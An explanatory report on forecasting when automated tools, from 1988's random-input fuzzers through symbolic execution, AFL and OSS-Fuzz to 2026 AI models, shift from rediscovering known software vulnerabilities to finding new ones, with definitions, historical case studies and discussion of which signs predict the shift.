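# Forecasting when automated systems move from rediscovering known software flaws to finding new ones

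## What counts as a new discovery, and what a forecast has to predict

Software vulnerability discovery is the search for defects in programs that let someone break a security rule, such as by reading another person's messages or taking over their computer. People do much of this work by reading code and experimenting with programs. Since 1988 they have also used automated tools. The first were simple programs that fed random input to other programs to make them crash, and by 2026 the tools included AI systems that can analyse source code directly. People usually test a new tool on known flaws first. Some tools later find flaws that nobody had reported, and people who have to fix software before attackers exploit it would like to know in advance when that will happen.

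The move from rediscovering known flaws to finding new ones is hard to forecast, partly because people who agree that a tool "finds new vulnerabilities" can mean very different things by that phrase.

### Flaws, numbers and checks

A bug is any defect in software. A vulnerability, or security flaw, is a defect that matters for security. A broader definition, in *Vulnerability* by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of reported flaws, covers any conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Implicit policies are not written down, so a finder and a maintainer can disagree about whether a bug is a security matter. A forecast therefore has to name who decides, and that is usually the maintainers.

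A known flaw is one that someone has already reported publicly. Once a flaw is public, it usually gets a CVE number, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* describes as a unique identifier that lets several parties know they are discussing the same flaw. A flaw class is a family of flaws with the same kind of cause, such as writing data past the end of the space reserved for it. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues these classes. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* (2025) explains that a CWE entry identifies a type of flaw, while a CVE number identifies one specific flaw in one product. A zero-day, as used here, is a flaw that the software's maintainers did not know about when someone found it.

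An exploit is a working demonstration that someone can use a flaw. An automatic check is a test that confirms a flaw without human judgement. *Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018), a survey of tools that feed generated inputs to software, calls such a check a "bug oracle", meaning a program that determines whether a given run broke a particular security policy. Early bug oracles detected only crashes. A tool with a good check can try a million guesses overnight and keep the few that pass, instead of handing them all to a person. But if an online shop accepts the same voucher twice, nothing crashes, and the *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CWE list, warns that automatic analysis may miss such "business logic" problems because they produce no clear error.

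A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text, including computer code, to predict what comes next, and as a result it can explain and write code. An agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can run a program, read the result and choose its next step.

### Five levels of novelty

The scale below is this report's own ordering, not an industry standard. An inspector looking for ways to break into a hotel illustrates how it works.

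1. Reproduce a known flaw from its description. The inspector has last year's report, which says that a plastic card opens the lock of room 12, and opens room 12 with a plastic card.
2. Find a known flaw without a description. The inspector has never seen the report, tries the doors, and gets into room 12.
3. Find a variant, meaning an unreported flaw that closely resembles a reported one. Having read about room 12, the inspector tries every door with the same make of lock. Room 31 opens too.
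4. Find an unreported flaw of a known class without such a lead. The inspector goes down to the cellar and finds a window that does not latch. Burglars have used unlatched windows for centuries, but nobody knew about this one.
5. Find a new class of flaw, or a new technique. The inspector notices that a certain musical note, played in the corridor, springs the electronic locks. No one had thought of sound as a way in, and every hotel with such locks now has something to check.

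The line between rediscovery and discovery falls between levels 2 and 3. A test's name can be misleading about which of the two it measures. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a benchmark of 40 web applications with known flaws. OpenAI runs most of it in what it calls a "0-day" configuration, in which the model gets neither a description of the flaw nor the source code. Because the flaws are already public, a high score is evidence only of level 2, and only if the model did not learn the answers in training (contamination).

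The levels rank how much of a lead the tool had and how unfamiliar its result is, not how difficult the flaw was to find. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find an unreported, critical flaw in a website add-on that more than 40,000 sites use. It took six hours. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published in April 2026, reports fixes for 271 flaws that an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found in the Firefox browser. Firefox is so well defended that, according to Mozilla, a single such bug would have been alarming a year earlier. Both cases count as new discoveries, so a forecast has to specify what kind of software it covers. Otherwise either case could settle it, and it would not predict much.

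### New flaws, old classes

Security people use "zero-day" for finds at levels 3, 4 and 5, and they disagree about what the term means. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three meanings of "zero day vulnerability": a flaw that neither the vendor nor the public knows about, one that became public before the vendor knew, and one that became public before a fix existed. It warns that two people can agree that something is a zero-day without realising that they define the term differently. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) describes a borderline case. A chip designer fixed a reported flaw in October 2022, Google found attackers using it in November, and Android did not release its own fix until the following April. The flaw was effectively a zero-day for phone owners, even though it had been discovered months earlier.

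The larger ambiguity is that a zero-day is usually a new instance of an old class of flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unreported flaws, used to review the zero-days that attackers had been caught using each year. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, classed 39 of that year's 58 as memory corruption, the standard way into software for decades, and thought only two stood out as novel. Both were novel in how the attackers used the flaws. One relied on "a classic integer overflow", a number too large for the space meant to hold it. The other stood out because it escaped a protected area using only logic errors, which was rare but had happened before. So on Stone's account, none of the 58 introduced a new class.

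Many zero-days do not even reach level 4. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) reports that a quarter of the zero-days detected that year were closely related to flaws already disclosed. For 2022, Google counted 17 variants of known flaws among 41 zero-days, though it allowed that defenders might simply have become better at recognising variants. Both reviews cover only flaws that attackers chose to use and failed to hide, and attackers have little reason to look for a new class of flaw while a known one still works. The reviews are therefore good evidence that attackers seldom need a new class, but weaker evidence about how often people could find one if they tried.

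The official catalogue of weaknesses has also grown slowly. It held 916 weaknesses in December 2020, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2020), and 956 after the release of 28 October 2026, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), a net gain of 40 types in almost six years. By comparison, the monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* add up to about 249,000 individual CVE records between January 2021 and October 2026. The gain of 40 probably overstates the number of new classes, since an entry may only record something engineers already recognised. For example, MITRE presents one of the October additions, on chip designs that behave differently in simulation and in the resulting circuit, as filling a gap in coverage.

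How often a "new class" turns up also depends on how narrowly the classes are defined. MITRE arranges weaknesses from very abstract "pillars", such as Incorrect Calculation, down through classes and bases to narrow types that it calls variants (a different sense from level 3). Almost no flaw falls outside the existing pillars, though a fair number fit none of the narrowest entries. Anyone forecasting level 5 has to specify the catalogue and how narrow a category counts beforehand, or people may disagree afterwards about whether the forecast came true.

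AI tools had not changed this by April 2026, when Mozilla wrote that its engineers had seen no AI-discovered flaw in Firefox that an elite human researcher could not have found. Mozilla does not expect future models to find entirely new kinds of flaw, because people design software like Firefox in modules so that other people can reason about it. This argument is sensible for Firefox but carries less weight for code that nobody fully understands, and Mozilla concedes in a footnote that AI-assisted development may produce more of that code.

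### Finding a flaw and using it

Epoch AI distinguishes vulnerability discovery, which means finding a weakness in software, from exploit development, which means taking advantage of a known weakness. The 2021 attack built on an integer overflow shows how much the two can differ. The flaw was ordinary, but the Project Zero researchers who analyzed the exploit ranked it among the most sophisticated they had ever seen.

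Progress in exploiting flaws is easy to mistake for progress in finding them, because most tests measure exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and put Claude Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Those benchmarks mostly test exploit development, so the index is a poor basis for forecasting when systems will find new flaws. There was no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models could still improve, and how far ahead Mythos Preview was at that task is disputed.

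Company thresholds also mix the two. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if it can, without human help, both identify flaws and develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world systems. In 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI gave that rating. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* mentions that a model can also qualify by carrying out a complete attack on a hardened target from a high-level instruction. A model that qualifies through zero-days must have been able to find new flaws by the time it qualified, and perhaps long before, but a model can qualify through a complete attack without having found any.

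Skill at spotting flaws and skill at building exploits help each other. A working exploit is about the best automatic check that a flaw is real, and Epoch AI suspects that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms partly because it was so good at building exploits. Better exploit development can therefore increase the number of confirmed finds even if the tool is no better at spotting flaws.

### Three dates a forecast can aim at

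"When will this tool start finding new flaws?" has at least three answers. One is the date of the first find, meaning the first new flaw that someone outside the project confirms. Another is the start of sustained yield, when such finds begin to arrive steadily. A third is the start of advance over existing tools, when the tool begins to find flaws that established tools had missed.

In 2031, the makers of a hypothetical tool called Lantern run it on a photo viewer, and the maintainers confirm one flaw that nobody had reported. Lantern then finds nothing for well over a year. After a redesign in 2033, it starts finding about ten confirmed flaws a month and keeps up that rate. But a sceptical maintainer runs a ten-year-old testing tool on the same programs for a weekend and finds nearly all of these flaws, because nobody had looked for them before. In 2035, Lantern finds twelve flaws in a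 browser that the older tools had searched for years. The sceptical maintainer runs the older tools again with the same budget, and they miss nine of the twelve.

Depending on the definition, Lantern made the transition in 2031, 2033 or 2035. Someone who predicted in 2030 that it would happen "by the end of 2032" was right about the first find and wrong about the other two dates, and could later choose the date that made the prediction correct. The dates could also come in a different order. If Lantern's first find had been in the browser, its advance over existing tools would also have dated from 2031.

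Each of the three dates needs a precise definition. A definition of sustained yield needs a number of flaws, a period and a budget, since ten finds a month at a hundred dollars each and ten at a million each are different achievements. Showing an advance over existing tools requires running the older tools with comparable effort. For all three dates, it also matters how much humans contributed and whether flaws are dated by discovery or publication. Epoch AI uses publication, which can come well after discovery.

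### What makes a sign useful

A sign is useful for forecasting if it comes before the event, is public at the time, and does not often appear without the event following.

The number of reported flaws is a poor predictor of when automated systems will start finding new ones, although it is the most obvious candidate. A flaw has to be found before anyone can publish it, so the count rises only after the discoveries it would need to predict. Organisations published 3,009 CVE records in November 2025 and 17,223 in November 2026, but any discoveries behind that increase had already happened. The count also changes for other reasons. Linux gained the right to assign its own CVE numbers in February 2024 and began numbering thousands of routine fixes, which, according to Epoch AI, inflated the totals for 2024 and 2025 without any new ability to find flaws.

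Counts of zero-days used in actual attacks have the same weakness. They rose from 25 in 2020 to 58 in 2021, and Stone attributes most of the rise to better detection and disclosure. Twelve of the 58 probably made the list only because Apple and Android had just begun to label such flaws in their security notices. A year later, Google reviewed the possible causes and found that better security can raise or lower the count, and so can worse security.

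Other signs come early enough but are not public. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, people with access had already been finding flaws with it. Those findings were excellent evidence, but only people inside the project could use them.

The test that people skip most often is whether a sign often appears without the event. Anyone who starts from a breakthrough and looks backwards will find something that came before it, but will miss the false alarms from years when nothing happened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a one-in-five chance that sustained yield will begin within two years, and that a certain sign comes before 80% of such events. If the sign also appears in 40% of the periods when no event follows, seeing it should raise the estimate only to one in three (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, against 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32). If it appears in just 10% of them,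 the estimate should rise to two in three (0.16 against 0.08).

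## Random testing and symbolic execution, 1988–2012

The first fuzzers found unreported defects the first time they were used, and their makers only later offered those defects as test cases for other tools. This differs from the order suggested by the five levels of novelty, in which a tool first reproduces known flaws, then finds them unaided, and only later finds new ones.

### A class project

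Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was working from home over a telephone line one night in the autumn of 1988 when a thunderstorm put noise on the line. The noise reached the university's computer as stray typed characters. This was normal, but Miller was surprised that text editors and other major programs crashed when they read the characters. According to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter he co-wrote, he offered the puzzle to a graduate class as one of several possible projects. Three teams attempted it, and only Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So succeeded.

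In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) tested 88 utilities, the everyday programs that come with an operating system, such as editors, compilers and mail readers. They fed them the output of fuzz, a program that does little more than produce random characters. They used seven versions of Unix, though they tried only a single program on one. Most inputs were between 1,000 and 100,000 characters long. A program failed if it crashed or hung, meaning that it stopped responding or ran forever. Any other result was a pass, so a compiler could pass even if its output was completely wrong, as Miller's textbook chapter points out.

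Between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities failed, depending on the system. The lowest rate was on IBM's AIX, where 12 of 49 programs failed even though AIX had gone through commercial product testing. The students traced the crashes to their causes. Many programs wrote past the end of an array because they never checked its length. Others used input functions that cannot limit how much they read, and the Internet worm of 1988 had exploited one of those functions to infect machines. These finds were at level 4 on the scale of novelty.

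It is less clear how many of the defects were vulnerabilities, because the study counted crashes and did not work out which ones an attacker could use. Miller and colleagues listed the search for security holes as future work, an idea they credited to an anonymous referee. Some of the defects that fuzz found may also not count as new, because users had probably already run into them. When Miller and colleagues asked Unix users in their department about bugs, all but one of those who answered had encountered bugs that they never reported, and about two-thirds of these bugs were serious.

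The method was not entirely new either. In *Has this been discussed on-list?*, a message to a Unix history mailing list, McIlroy (2022) recalls an earlier, simpler test by "Dennis", presumably Unix co-creator Dennis Ritchie. The test used a single input, and McIlroy remembers it as remarkably effective.

Random testing skipped the stage of rediscovery because random characters took almost no effort to generate, a crash confirmed that a flaw was real, and hardly anyone had tried this on these programs before. Practising on known flaws makes sense when each attempt takes a lot of effort, or when nobody can tell a real find from a false one. The benchmark came after the discoveries. One reason the paper gives for the study's importance is that it supplies a large list of real bugs on which researchers can evaluate more sophisticated methods. A forecaster in 1988 who was waiting for a tool to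 score well on known flaws would have missed the move to finding new ones.

### Hostile reviews and a surprising repeat

Miller recalls that the reviewers at the first journal he tried were harsh, and that one suggested he think about leaving computer science. By his account, the paper had too few equations and too little formal prose for the software-testing field of the day. *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals, found other reviewers and published it in December 1990. Miller's recollection may be a little unfair to his critics, but the paper already contained the failure rates, and anyone could download the tools and check them. The reviewers seem to have judged the method by how sophisticated it looked and paid little attention to how much it found.

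Hayman (1990) told other Unix users that every Unix programmer could benefit from the article, in a message posted that same December, *Reliability of Unix utilities*. The article won an award in 2022 for work on dependable computing, according to UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*.

Miller's team was too pessimistic in its own forecasts about the method. In the original paper, they expected to reach the limits of their tools after a few rounds of fixing and retesting. When they repeated the study five years later, they expected to have difficulty finding many bugs in the new versions. But *Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) reports that 15% to 43% of the utilities on seven commercial systems still failed. Failure rates were lower for the free alternatives, at 9% for Linux and 6% for the GNU utilities.

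About 40% of the bugs from the first study remained unchanged, although people had fetched more than 2,000 copies of the tools and bug lists. Other bugs found in 1995 had probably been there all along, hidden by earlier bugs that crashed the program first. The three systems tested in both studies became more reliable, but perhaps by less than the 1995 study suggests. It lists failure rates for Sun's system of 29% in the first study and 23% in the second. The original paper gave the first rate as 25.3%, based on a slightly different count of programs, which would make Sun's improvement about 2 percentage points instead of 6.

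The 1995 team also sent random data to network services, the programs that answer requests from other computers, and could not crash any of them. They took this as good news for network safety, but it was rather weak evidence, because a service can reject random characters in its first checks and still have flaws in the code that runs afterward. The team saw something similar in their own tests of programs with windows and menus, where input in the expected format got past the basic checks and deeper into the code.

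### The same tools thirty years later

*Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018), by an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, reran Miller's old code with the same random inputs on modern versions of Linux. Of 81 utilities in the newest release of Ubuntu, one crashed and one hung, a failure rate of 2%. The rate for Linux in 1995 was 9% of 55 utilities. The crash came from a flaw in a program that translates Fortran 77, and the flaw seems to date from about 1989. The engineer writes that Miller's team would have found it in 1995 if they had tested a Fortran compiler on Linux.

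*The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2021) reported that random testing with updated tools still found bugs. On Linux 9 of 74 utilities failed (12%), on macOS 12 of 76 (16%), and on FreeBSD 15 of 78 (19%). Some of the bugs dated back to 1994 and others only to 2019.

Both studies tested Ubuntu 18.04, within about two years of each other, but the older one found a failure rate of 2% and the newer one 12%. The newer study used much larger inputs, up to about 100 million characters, and three of its nine Linux failures needed more than the 100,000 characters used in the old tests. It also varied the programs' startup options and tested a somewhat different set of programs. A tool may stop finding flaws only because it has been used in the same way each time, and a modest change in effort can turn up more.

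### Symbolic execution in three lines

Random testing has an obvious weakness, which a harmless program shows:

```
read x
y = 3 * x + 1
if y == 1000: print "hello"
```

If x is a 32-bit number, only one of its roughly 4.3 billion possible values makes the program print the greeting. A fuzzer that tries values at random will almost certainly never hit that value.

Symbolic execution treats x as an unknown, as in school algebra. After the second line, the tool records that y equals 3x + 1. At the third line the program can go two ways, so the tool copies the run and follows both. Each copy has a path condition, the list of everything that must be true of the input for the program to take that path. One copy's path condition is 3x + 1 = 1000, and the other's is 3x + 1 ≠ 1000.

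The tool then passes each path condition to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions or shows that none exist. The solver returns x = 333 for the first copy and any other number, such as 0, for the second, which gives two test cases that together cover both paths through the program.

To find flaws, the tool adds extra branches to the program's own. Before a division, it uses the solver to check whether the divisor could be zero on this path, and before a memory access, whether the address could be out of bounds. If either error is possible, the solver supplies an input that triggers it. Anyone can run the original program on that input and see it fail, so flaws found by symbolic execution are easy to confirm automatically.

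The survey by Manès and colleagues cites two early papers on symbolic execution, William Howden's 1975 paper on generating test data and James King's 1976 paper "Symbolic execution and program testing". Three decades passed before the method found many serious bugs in widely used programs.

### Too many paths, and faster solvers

One obstacle was the number of paths through a program. A program with n independent branches has 2ⁿ paths, so twenty branches give about a million paths and thirty give about a billion. Even small utilities have far more than thirty branches. A loop whose length depends on the input adds another path for each extra iteration.

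Researchers at Stanford University built two tools that made this manageable in practice. The earlier one was EXE, and Cadar, Ganesh and colleagues (2006) explain in *EXE* how they reduced the number of queries sent to the solver. Suppose again that a program has n unrelated branches. On every path, the tool has to check at each branch whether each direction is possible, which takes 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ queries, or 2(2ⁿ − 1) in total. Because the branches are unrelated, most of these queries are repeats. EXE separates the unrelated conditions and stores the results, so it needs only 2n queries. For twenty branches, the total falls from 2,097,150 to 40.

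EXE still has to follow about a million paths, and branches in real programs are rarely so independent. In tests on five real programs, EXE's optimisations made two run three to four times faster, two slightly faster, and one slightly slower.

Replacing the solver brought a larger gain. The team's previous solver took 60,366 seconds on a collection of 8,495 problems and timed out on 546 of them after a minute each. A new solver, STP, finished them all in 110 seconds. It translates each problem into a long formula of true-or-false statements and passes it to a SAT solver, a program specialised for such formulas. Cadar and colleagues wrote that they had designed STP to exploit the "extreme improvement" in SAT solvers over the previous decade. STP and the previous solver ran on the same kind of machine, so the roughly 550-fold speedup came from better software.

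KLEE, a complete redesign of EXE, followed two years later. Cadar, Dunbar and Engler report in *KLEE* (2008) that its optimisations cut average run time on the same work from 300 seconds to 20, mostly by avoiding queries to the solver. When testing a typical small utility, KLEE held up to about 51,000 unfinished runs in one gigabyte of memory, which few workstations had in the mid-1990s. It could not follow them all to the end, so it alternated between picking runs at random and favouring those that looked likely to reach new code soon.

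### What the tools found

EXE found flaws in code that people had already searched. Its targets included the Berkeley Packet Filter, which decides which network traffic a program receives, and a widely used library for matching text patterns, both of which auditors had examined. An audit is a tougher comparison than Miller had in 1988, when the programs had mostly faced ordinary testing. The EXE paper also describes a 24-line example program that its authors wrote. They kept making mistakes when they tried to work out by hand what it could do, and eventually used EXE to find out.

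Before KLEE, tools had worked well on a few hand-picked examples, but Cadar and colleagues wrote that it was an open question whether the method had any hope of working consistently on real applications. They ran KLEE on 452 programs and found 56 serious bugs. Ten were in Coreutils, the 89 basic GNU utilities, which they considered perhaps the most heavily tested set of open-source programs. That was more than all the crashing bugs people had reported in Coreutils from 2006 through 2008. The Coreutils developers had already fixed one of the ten in an unreleased version, and they confirmed and fixed the other nine within two days.

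The paper's summary lists only one of the 56 bugs as a security vulnerability, and it was in an experimental operating system called HiStar. Most of the others were memory errors, which often matter for security, but the paper does not assess which ones do. KLEE's results are therefore firm evidence that it could steadily find new bugs, but weaker evidence that it could do the same for vulnerabilities.

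The KLEE paper compares KLEE with random testing on 15 utilities, but it measures how much of the code each method reached, not how many flaws each found. KLEE reached much more. Random testing got stuck early, and running 44% more random tests raised the share of code reached by only one percentage point. Miller's records contain some indirect evidence that KLEE could find flaws that older tools missed. KLEE found a flaw in pr, a program that prepares text for printing, that had been there since at least 1992. Miller's team had fuzzed GNU's version of pr in 1995 without a failure. Fuzzing had therefore missed the flaw, but this is not a fair comparison, because the 1995 test was brief and used only random text.

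Microsoft's SAGE, which Godefroid, Levin and Molnar described in *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (2008), starts from a valid file, such as a picture, and follows one path through a program. It then reverses the conditions along that path one at a time and solves for new files that follow the other branches. On an unpatched version of Windows, SAGE found a flaw in the handling of animated cursors that Microsoft had fixed in 2007. Extensive random fuzzing and automatic code analysis had missed it. In the same early period, SAGE found more than 30 new bugs in Windows applications already on sale.

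The next two systems, both from Carnegie Mellon University, also built exploits for the flaws they found. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues described the first in *AEG* (2011), short for automatic exploit generation. It analysed 14 open-source projects and produced 16 working exploits, two of them for unknown flaws. Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues presented the second, Mayhem, in *Unleashing Mayhem on Binary Code* (2012). Mayhem worked on compiled programs without their source code, and found 29 exploitable flaws in Linux and Windows programs, two of them previously undocumented. A later version of Mayhem won a US government contest in 2016.

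| Tool | What the paper counts | Already known | New | Share new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLEE (2008), Coreutils and BusyBox | Crashes and memory errors | 2 | 29 | 94% |
| SAGE (2008) | Bugs in Windows software | 1 | More than 30 | About 97% |
| AEG (2011) | Working exploits | 14 | 2 | 13% |
| Mayhem (2012) | Exploitable flaws | 27 | 2 | 7% |

In KLEE's row, "already known" means that the developers had fixed the bug in unreleased code. BusyBox is a compact set of utilities for small devices.

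Tools lower in the table seem worse at finding new flaws, probably because the researchers chose their programs differently. KLEE's developers tested whole collections of current software, in which most of the known bugs were already gone. AEG's developers picked programs from public lists of vulnerabilities, so most of the flaws it found were bound to be known ones. They also needed flaws that AEG could turn into exploits, a much narrower target than crashes.

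The share of new flaws is therefore a poor measure of how close a tool is to discovery. Whether the tool found any new flaws at all is more informative. AEG and Mayhem both did, even though their makers had largely chosen the test programs for reasons other than finding new flaws. Both papers reported rediscovered and new flaws together, so anyone relying on published results could not have seen rediscovery first and used it to predict discovery.

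### What a forecaster could have seen

Before Miller's project, the useful evidence for a forecaster was that users of the programs being tested were meeting serious bugs and not reporting them. A short survey revealed this afterwards and could have done so just as easily a year earlier, but nobody seems to have thought of asking. There was no technical advance to watch for, since a random character generator was easy to write long before 1988 and, if McIlroy remembers correctly, Ritchie had already shown that a single bad input could do damage.

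Solver speed was a real but vague sign that symbolic execution might soon find new flaws. It was public, since solvers competed in open contests, and STP was joint winner of one division in 2006. But SAT solvers had been getting faster for about ten years, so a forecaster who watched only their speed would have had little reason to choose 2006 over 2002. Earlier tools had found a handful of new flaws in a few hand-picked programs, which was a more specific clue that something like KLEE might soon work on hundreds. These were the first discoveries, so a forecaster could not have used them to predict when discovery would begin, but they did come before tools found new flaws steadily.

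KLEE found ten fatal errors in Coreutils, even though the last publicly reported vulnerability in it was three years old when Cadar and colleagues began. That record would have misled people into thinking there was little left to find. A lack of recent reports can mean that a program is clean, or only that current methods have stopped finding flaws in it.

Reviewers had become more receptive to automatic bug-finding by then. Cadar noted in a 2009 talk on KLEE that the paper had won a best-paper award at a leading operating systems conference, a very different reception from Miller's. But expert approval did not predict which method would spread. Miller's textbook chapter mentions SAGE as a research project and states that, as of 2025, no fuzzer in common use analyses a program's logic as SAGE does. SAGE was used heavily inside Microsoft, but elsewhere most people adopted fuzzers that still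 guess at random and record which parts of the program each guess reaches.

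## Coverage-guided fuzzing, 2013–2023

The best known of these fuzzers is American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michal Zalewski, then a security engineer at Google, had released by December 2013. AFL creates new test inputs by changing earlier ones that reached a new part of the program. This method is called coverage-guided fuzzing because the share of a program's code that a set of tests reaches is its code coverage.

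### Learning from near misses

A blind fuzzer doesn't use rejected inputs to choose later ones. Suppose a program accepts only pictures, which all start with the same four bytes. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a random guess gets all four right about once in 4.3 billion tries (256⁴). But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, and the fuzzer can detect when an input passes another check, it can find the first byte, keep it and move on to the second. By trying each value in turn, it finds all four in at most 1,024 tries (4 × 256).

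AFL adds small markers to a program while compiling it. These markers record each step from one piece of code to the next (Zalewski, 2014, *(kind of) new tool*). When an input causes a step that AFL has not recorded before, AFL keeps that input and makes further random changes to it.

*Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (Zalewski, 2014) describes running AFL on a program that reads JPEG pictures, starting from a text file containing only the word "hello". Within a millisecond or so, AFL detected that changing the first byte in a certain way sent the program down a slightly different path, though the program still rejected the file. To Zalewski's surprise, after about six hours on an eight-core computer, AFL had produced a valid picture, a blank grey strip 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall.

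Feedback helps only if a close guess has a different effect from a distant one. The three-line program in the previous section prints its greeting only when x is 333, and it tests the whole number at once. It takes the same path for 334 as for 5, so AFL's feedback doesn't show that 334 is closer. Zalewski thought that tools able to handle such checks quickly and reliably in large programs were "probably still years away".

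The idea of using feedback predated AFL. According to Zalewski's *Historical Notes*, on the website of AFL's successor, AFL++, Tavis Ormandy used code coverage to choose good starting inputs in 2007 and found a significant number of vulnerabilities. Zalewski released a feedback-driven fuzzer called Bunny that year, but abandoned it because it was fragile and did little better than plain guessing. Clever fuzzers could also be too slow. If feedback makes each run 10 times more likely to find a bug but 100 times slower, the fuzzer finds a tenth as many bugs per hour. AFL ran most programs at close to their normal speed and needed almost no configuration. A forecaster who judged the idea by its logic in 2007 could easily have expected it to succeed six years before it did.

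### Making silent failures visible

A fuzzer also has to detect errors. Miller's students could count only crashes and hangs, but many memory errors cause neither. A program that reads past the end of its data often keeps running with whatever values are stored there.

A memory-error detector, or sanitizer, checks a program's use of memory as it runs and reports errors even when they wouldn't crash the program. An older detector, Valgrind, had helped to find hundreds of significant bugs in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. But according to Chromium Blog's *Testing Chromium* (2011), it made tests at least ten times slower, a serious handicap for fuzzing, which depends on millions of runs. Google's new detector, AddressSanitizer, slowed programs by only 73% on average. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues reported in *AddressSanitizer* (2012) that the tool had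 already found more than 300 previously unknown bugs in Chromium. Vyukov (2013) listed 289 bugs it found there in its first ten months, all from two old classes of flaw. In 201 of them, the program used memory it had already freed, and in the other 88 it went outside the space reserved for its data.

Fuzzing was steadily finding new flaws in Chromium before AFL was public. LWN's *Fuzzing for Security (The Chromium Blog)* (2012) quotes Google saying that ClusterFuzz, its continuous fuzzing system, had detected 95 unique vulnerabilities between the end of 2011 and April 2012. Arya's *The Evolution of Fuzzing in Finding the Unknowns*, a Google engineering manager's history of the company's work, dates the rise of sanitizers to 2012–2013 and that of coverage-guided fuzzers to 2014–2015. Faster checks and more computers were enough to produce a sustained yield of new flaws, so anyone who watched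 only for better ways of generating inputs would have missed its start.

### New flaws in a trusted library

AFL's early finds included two flaws in widely used libraries for decoding JPEG images, which Zalewski (2013) announced in *bugs in IJG jpeg6b & libjpeg-turbo*. The flaws could let a website read leftover data from a browser's memory. Zalewski could recall no report of a serious vulnerability in the original IJG library since 1998, despite countless attempts to fuzz it. This suggests that AFL was an advance over existing tools by December 2013, although nobody seems to have checked by rerunning the older fuzzers with the same effort.

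It is debatable whether one of the two flaws was new. Zalewski learned that someone had noticed the same problem in 2003, when a document displayed incorrectly, and that developers had written a fix. The fix barely spread for ten years because nobody recognised the problem as a security issue. A forecast about first finds therefore has to specify whether a known bug counts as new when someone first recognises it as a vulnerability.

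Other people soon used AFL far more widely than Zalewski did. Zalewski's list of notable finds, in *American fuzzy lop*, covers well over 100 programs, including Firefox, Internet Explorer and parts of Linux. In a talk, *Fix all the bugs*, the journalist and fuzzing specialist Hanno Böck said that AFL had found bugs in every major piece of software written in C that interprets structured input.

### Heartbleed as a test case

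Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses to encrypt connections. It let attackers read parts of a server's memory. It first appeared in a version released in March 2012 and became public on 7 April 2014. Before then, Neel Mehta of Google had found it first, and the security company Codenomicon had found it separately with a fuzzer built for that kind of connection. People wondered whether a general-purpose fuzzer could also have found it before it became public.

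Wheeler (2015) had speculated that AFL and AddressSanitizer together could have found Heartbleed. One year after the flaw became public, Böck (2015), in *How Heartbleed could've been found*, reported that the two tools found it in about six hours. He had tried not to use his knowledge of the flaw. Kostya Serebryany, one of AddressSanitizer's developers, then repeated the result faster with libFuzzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer he had written.

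This was a fairly easy case of rediscovery at level 2. Böck knew that this version of OpenSSL contained a serious flaw. AFL could handle only files, so he wrote a program that turned the opening messages of a connection into files, and he fuzzed the first of those messages. Someone without hindsight might have spent the six hours on a different part of OpenSSL. In *Re*, a reply on a security mailing list, Arnold (2015) called the trick clever but doubted that it would work far beyond the opening messages of a handful of protocols.

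The experiment would also have been difficult before Heartbleed became public. AFL was available but barely known, and Böck remembered failing to make an earlier version work with AddressSanitizer. Arnold's message quotes Zalewski wondering whether AFL had been too awkward to set up for this purpose.

Böck's rediscovery of Heartbleed came after the first new discoveries, so it could not have signalled them. AddressSanitizer had found hundreds of new bugs in Chromium by 2012, and AFL had found the JPEG flaws by 2013 and two variants of the Shellshock flaw in 2014. Böck's experiment did come before fuzzing began finding large numbers of new bugs across open-source software at the end of 2016. But when he ran the same test on the latest version of OpenSSL, the program that had contained Heartbleed, it found nothing.

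The experiment was better evidence of how few resources fuzzing required. Free tools could now find, in six hours of computing, a flaw that had gone unnoticed for two years, so a forecaster had reason to expect more people to use them. Heartbleed may also have sped up adoption by persuading organisations to pay for fuzzing. Google later cited Heartbleed as an example of the damage that easily found bugs can do.

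### Fuzzing as a permanent service

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016 to fuzz important open-source software continuously and free of charge. According to Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016), the service initially combined libFuzzer with AddressSanitizer and ran them on many computers. For each part of a program, someone still has to write a fuzz target, a short test program that passes generated input to the code under test.

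OSS-Fuzz found more than 425 security issues in ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program, and its relative GraphicsMagick. Gaynor and a colleague added ImageMagick to the service in December 2017 and GraphicsMagick two months later, and it began finding issues in each within hours. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* quotes the expert Böck's mistaken view that ImageMagick had no flaws left that were trivial to find by fuzzing. Miller's team had made the same mistake in the 1990s, when it expected few bugs to remain after the first round of testing.

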